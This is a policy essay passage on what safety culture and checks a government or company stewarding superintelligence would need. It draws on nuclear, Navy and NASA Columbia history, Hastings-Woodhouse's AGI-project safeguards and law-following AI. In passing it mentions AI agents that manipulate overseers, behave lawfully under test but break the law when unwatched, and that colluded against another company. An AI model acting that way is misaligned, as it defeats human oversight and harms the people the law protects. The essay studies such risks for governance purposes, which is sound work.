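A ban on superintelligence remains a distant prospect. The day after the United States announced the dialogue, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Talks about incidents do not require either country to slow down, which is probably why they were possible. The verification that Scher and colleagues want would require both governments to reveal where their AI chips are and let inspectors see how the chips are being used.

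## What character does a steward need?

A security agency, a company or a coalition of governments could ignore a warning from its own staff. Counting a project's chips won't show inspectors how its managers treat an engineer who brings bad news. Researchers have studied how organisations handle warnings from staff in nuclear plants, on aircraft carriers and at NASA, and their findings apply to every possible steward.

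### The first task sets the culture

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that an agency's culture grows out of the main task its early staff had to perform. People who are good at that task win promotion and hire others like themselves. Their successors give less energy to the agency's other duties and resist new ones that don't fit the culture. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of narcotics cases for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents.

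If Wilson is right, a steward's first assignment may matter more than anything legislators add later. A project founded to beat China will hire and promote people who are good at working fast. If Congress gave it a safety duty five years later, the staff might well treat that duty the way the Atomic Energy Commission treated reactor safety when it also had to promote reactors.

An institution's culture can change after a disaster. The US Navy set up a new safety programme two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people. But the steward of a superintelligence might not survive its first disaster to learn from it.

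### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there had stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

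Perrow blamed two features of the system more than he blamed the operators. It was complex, so its parts affected one another in ways nobody had foreseen or could quickly understand. It was also tightly coupled, meaning each failure led to the next with little time to step in. He argued that any system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

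Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. On an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets in quick succession beside fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are barely 20 and will soon leave, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited constant training, duplicate checks, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if they see danger.

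Other safety researchers argue that these lessons are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so if high reliability was possible anywhere, it should have been possible there. But Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

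During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin wrongly, so it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

In another case, a safeguard created the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders in the United States might have thought an attack had begun.

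*Limits of safety* (1995), a short summary of this research, gives three reasons for such failures: backup devices often share a hidden weakness, one failure quickly causes others, and people's narrow interests keep them from learning from mistakes. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, but almost any near miss can count for either side. His critics can reply that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident and that somebody did stop the planes at Volk Field.

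A steward can copy the habits of aircraft carrier crews without settling this argument or assuming that those habits will be enough. Advanced AI fits Perrow's description uncomfortably well. Nobody planned for OpenAI's agents to join forces against Hugging Face, and if AI speeds up research, people will have less time between a mistake and its consequences.

### The pictures NASA didn't take

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing and made a hole in it. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and the wing failed, killing all seven astronauts.

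Engineers had seen the strike on film the day after launch. They couldn't tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to get them or otherwise inspect the damage. On the seventh day of the flight, one manager called the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the effort.

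The engineers had sent one request for pictures through their own department instead of through Ham's chain of command, so managers saw it as a technical wish. Managers also wanted to know whether the pictures were a "mandatory" requirement, which was hard to show without seeing the wing. At a meeting on 24 January, Ham's team discussed the foam and concluded that it might mean repairs after landing but didn't threaten the flight, and the official minutes left out this discussion.

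The engineers' own analysis was also wrong. A computer model had suggested that heat might burn through the damaged wing, but they thought the model was too pessimistic. When a manager asked a group of them on 27 January whether they agreed that the shuttle was safe, they all did. Most of the structural engineers still wanted the pictures, but they had stopped asking because of procedure, deference and a tight schedule. Nobody had ordered them to keep quiet or threatened them. Pictures might have made a difference, because the investigators thought that NASA could have attempted a rescue with another shuttle.

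NASA was a civilian agency with a tradition of openness and an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared it unfavourably with the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Navy managers ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a plan, they have to look for its faults themselves. The people who set the programme's technical requirements do not answer to the people responsible for cost and schedule.

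This comparison counts against the idea that civilian status produces a good safety culture. But it also makes the Navy look better than it should, because the Navy had decades of experience with reactors whose physics it understood well, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment. Nobody yet understands advanced AI as well as the Navy understands a reactor.

### Six traits and their costs

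A steward's mandate should not reward speed. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA managers had a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004, the deadline for launching an important part of the International Space Station. People watching that clock saw damaged tiles as a source of delay. Legislators can leave deadlines and rivals out of a steward's founding law and promise to maintain its budget during a pause. But staff who get no credit for progress may put off useful work indefinitely, so the mandate should also make them account for the harm caused by waiting.

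Protected dissent would have helped *Columbia*'s engineers if somebody had been required to answer them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous and can appeal. American law already protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when nobody has seen that kind of AI failure before. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and each added channel for reporting secret information increases the risk of a leak.

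Independent auditors keep a project from judging its own work. The space shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, which weakened its pre-flight checks. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit outside the Air Force's launch programme, checks whether each of the Air Force's rockets is ready. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2.9% of launches under this system failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. The checks can't explain the whole gap, because the rockets and budgets also differed. Auditing AI would take up the time of scarce experts, and spies could try to recruit each of them.

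A steward can be open about its rules while keeping model weights, test questions and intelligence reports secret. It can publish what it counts as dangerous, who may order a halt and how often someone has overruled a halt. Secret rules can go unchallenged for years, as those behind the NSA's collection of phone records did. Publishing the rules also has a drawback, because a rival that knows them can guess when the project will have to stop.

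A steward must also obey the law even when its leaders think they have a good reason not to. Otherwise, its other duties last only until somebody powerful finds them inconvenient. Obedience will sometimes prevent a sensible action in an emergency that legislators didn't foresee. Legislators can reduce this problem by granting emergency powers in advance and having a court review how officials use them.

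Those powers, and the steward's own, should end on a set date. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and the rule held for centuries until Sulla took the office without a limit in 82 BC. American law has a weaker rule: a national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 40 years. A deadline does little if the person who holds the power can extend it. Renewal should require a new vote of the legislature, and another body should keep enough staff and computing power to take over. The deadline could still fall in the middle of a crisis, or leaders could rush dangerous work to finish before it.

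### Who could override the safeguards?

Hastings-Woodhouse applies several of these ideas to a single AGI project run by the US government, without saying whether the government should start one.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by asking a designated senior colleague, who would have to comply. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a Board would decide whether to resume if nobody below it had settled the matter. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production line pull a cord to stop the line. The President could also order a halt, for instance if another country threatened to attack.

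The project would also have to stop at fixed points, even if nobody was worried: before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before they gave it access to more systems or data. At each point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and more than a simple majority of the Board would have to accept it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas *Columbia*'s engineers had to show that something was wrong.

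Congress would give the Board its powers by law. The Board's members would be mostly civilians and experts on catastrophic AI risks. A separate team would estimate the chance of disaster at each stage but would have no say in whether to proceed, so that a wish to continue would be less likely to bias its estimates. Internal auditors would check that everyone followed the rules.

| Safeguard | Who uses it | Who could override it |
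|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Any technical employee; the President | Senior staff can refuse to extend an employee's pause; the Board can let training resume |
| Safety case | Technical teams write it; the Board votes on it | The Board can accept weak evidence |
| Binding Board | Approves large training runs and internal uses of models | The President can replace its members; Congress can change the law |
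| Risk monitors | Estimate the chance of catastrophe | The Board can go ahead despite a high estimate |
| Internal auditors | Check compliance and hear dissent | Whoever appoints them can dismiss them |

Most of these lines lead back to the President. Hastings-Woodhouse published the plan nine months before the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which would almost certainly let the President dismiss the Board's members at will. The plan also suggests a special inspector general as the auditor, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

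Careful drafting of the law would help a little. Suppose the Board had five seats and the law required four votes to continue the project, with an empty seat counting as a vote against. A President who dismissed two doubters would have only three votes left, and would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. If the law required only four-fifths of the sitting members, dismissing the doubters would be enough.

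A larger gap in the plan is that the Board would judge whether a model was technically safe but not what the government used it for. If a President wanted to use a well-aligned model to spy on opponents, the Board would have no grounds to object. Hastings-Woodhouse tells planners to prepare for an attempted coup inside the project, but leaves others to address the wider danger of concentrated power and sets no date for the project to end.

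### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another check would be built into the AI systems. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse to do anything illegal. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever the likely benefit to its boss was greater than the likely punishment. The requirement is meant to replace some of the protection that people lose when a leader no longer needs soldiers and clerks who might refuse illegal orders.

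In one hypothetical case, a prisoner needs medicine every day to keep his sight. The warden, angry at him for being rude to a guard, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States today, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the civil rights law, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. An agent that refused to forge the note would have protected him better than a lawsuit could.

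O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue for following the law rather than a broader moral code. They reason that legislatures pass laws democratically, anyone can look them up, and courts can settle arguments about what they mean, while no moral code has all three advantages.

But an agent can't wait for a court each time it receives an order, so somebody has to decide how it should read the law. If it used its own judgement, it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it in thousands of offices at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. When making these predictions, it would also have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon.

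The President has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually leaves this to lawyers in the Justice Department. If agents had to accept those interpretations, the President's own lawyers could remove the agents' check on presidential power. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote a memo that defined torture very narrowly, and the department withdrew it only in 2004. An AI interrogator that deferred to them could have abused prisoners for two years while following the law as those lawyers interpreted it.

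A single judge with this job would be extraordinarily powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of federal judges chosen at random from around the country. Until a panel ruled, an agent could refuse any doubtful order whose effects would be hard to undo and pass it to an accountable human official.

Agents can also be too obedient. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them loosely, so agents that followed every rule to the letter could make ordinary life miserable. The duty to obey the law should probably cover constitutional rights and serious crimes before it extends to minor matters such as parking.

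Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether engineers can make the duty to follow the law last, since an agent might behave lawfully in tests and break the law when fewer people are watching. Whoever trains the agents could also remove the duty, so outsiders would need to test the versions the government uses. Even an agent that reliably followed the law would not prevent abuse that a legislature had made legal. Law-following AI should work best against flagrant crimes, such as an order to arrest opposition leaders without charge, because recognizing them requires little legal interpretation.

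### Why adding overseers may not help

To see why it matters who can override the safeguards, suppose for illustration that an auditor, a court and a legislative committee each have a 20% chance of missing a grave abuse. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one chief can silence all three by dismissing them or feeding them the same false information. Abuse goes unnoticed if the chief succeeds, or if the chief fails and all three miss it anyway. The probability that it goes unnoticed is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, more than 13 times as high as before.

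A fourth overseer under the same chief would reduce this only to about 10.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%. Moving one of the original three out of the chief's reach lowers it far more. That overseer still misses the abuse 20% of the time. The probability that the other two both fail, either because the chief silences them or because they both miss the abuse, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6%. All three therefore fail 0.2 × 0.136 of the time, or about 2.7%.

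In practice the 10% would vary. A chief committing a grave abuse has more reason than usual to silence people, so the danger is greatest when the overseers are most needed. The overseers' mistakes may also be correlated, just as backup devices can share a weakness.

A government should ask who appoints, pays and informs each overseer before it adds another. A company should ask the same about its board and any trust that oversees it.

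### Would the checks lose the race?

A steward with all these checks might fall behind a rival with none. If each of the four reviews in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan took two weeks and all other work stopped during them, every new model would be delayed by eight weeks, about a third of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. False alarms would also cause delays. If each of three overseers could halt the work and had a 5% chance of doing so needlessly in a given month, there would be at least one needless halt in about 14% of months.

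Some of the traits take almost no time. Publishing the rules, obeying them and setting a date to hand back power needn't delay a training run by a day. Teams can write much of a safety case while a model is still training. Urgent warnings can travel fast, even in a large bureaucracy. Within a year of setting up a special system for critical intelligence, the US government had cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

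Accidents cause delays too, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. NASA didn't fly another shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger* exploded in 1986, or for almost 30 months after it lost *Columbia*. Photographing *Columbia*'s wing to check for damage would have taken a few days at most. A project that skips its checks to save eight weeks may lose more time than that to an accident, and may never restart.

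Leaders may also be wrong about how close the race is. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who track China's progress separate from the people building AGI, because the builders have a reason to exaggerate that progress.

The objection is still serious if a reckless rival is only a few months behind. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than those of 2025, so a project that followed the plan would have to wait for a scientific breakthrough. The plan would also limit how much AI could speed up the project's own research, because research that went 30 times faster would need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. A rival without that limit could overtake the project in an intelligence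 explosion.

No institutional design removes that choice between a dangerous step and a dangerous rival, but a law can at least specify who makes it. The managers of the Navy's submarine programme can waive a safety requirement only with approval from the separate organisations that set and verify it. An AI project could follow the same rule, and also require whoever grants a waiver to name the one model it covers and give the legislature written reasons.
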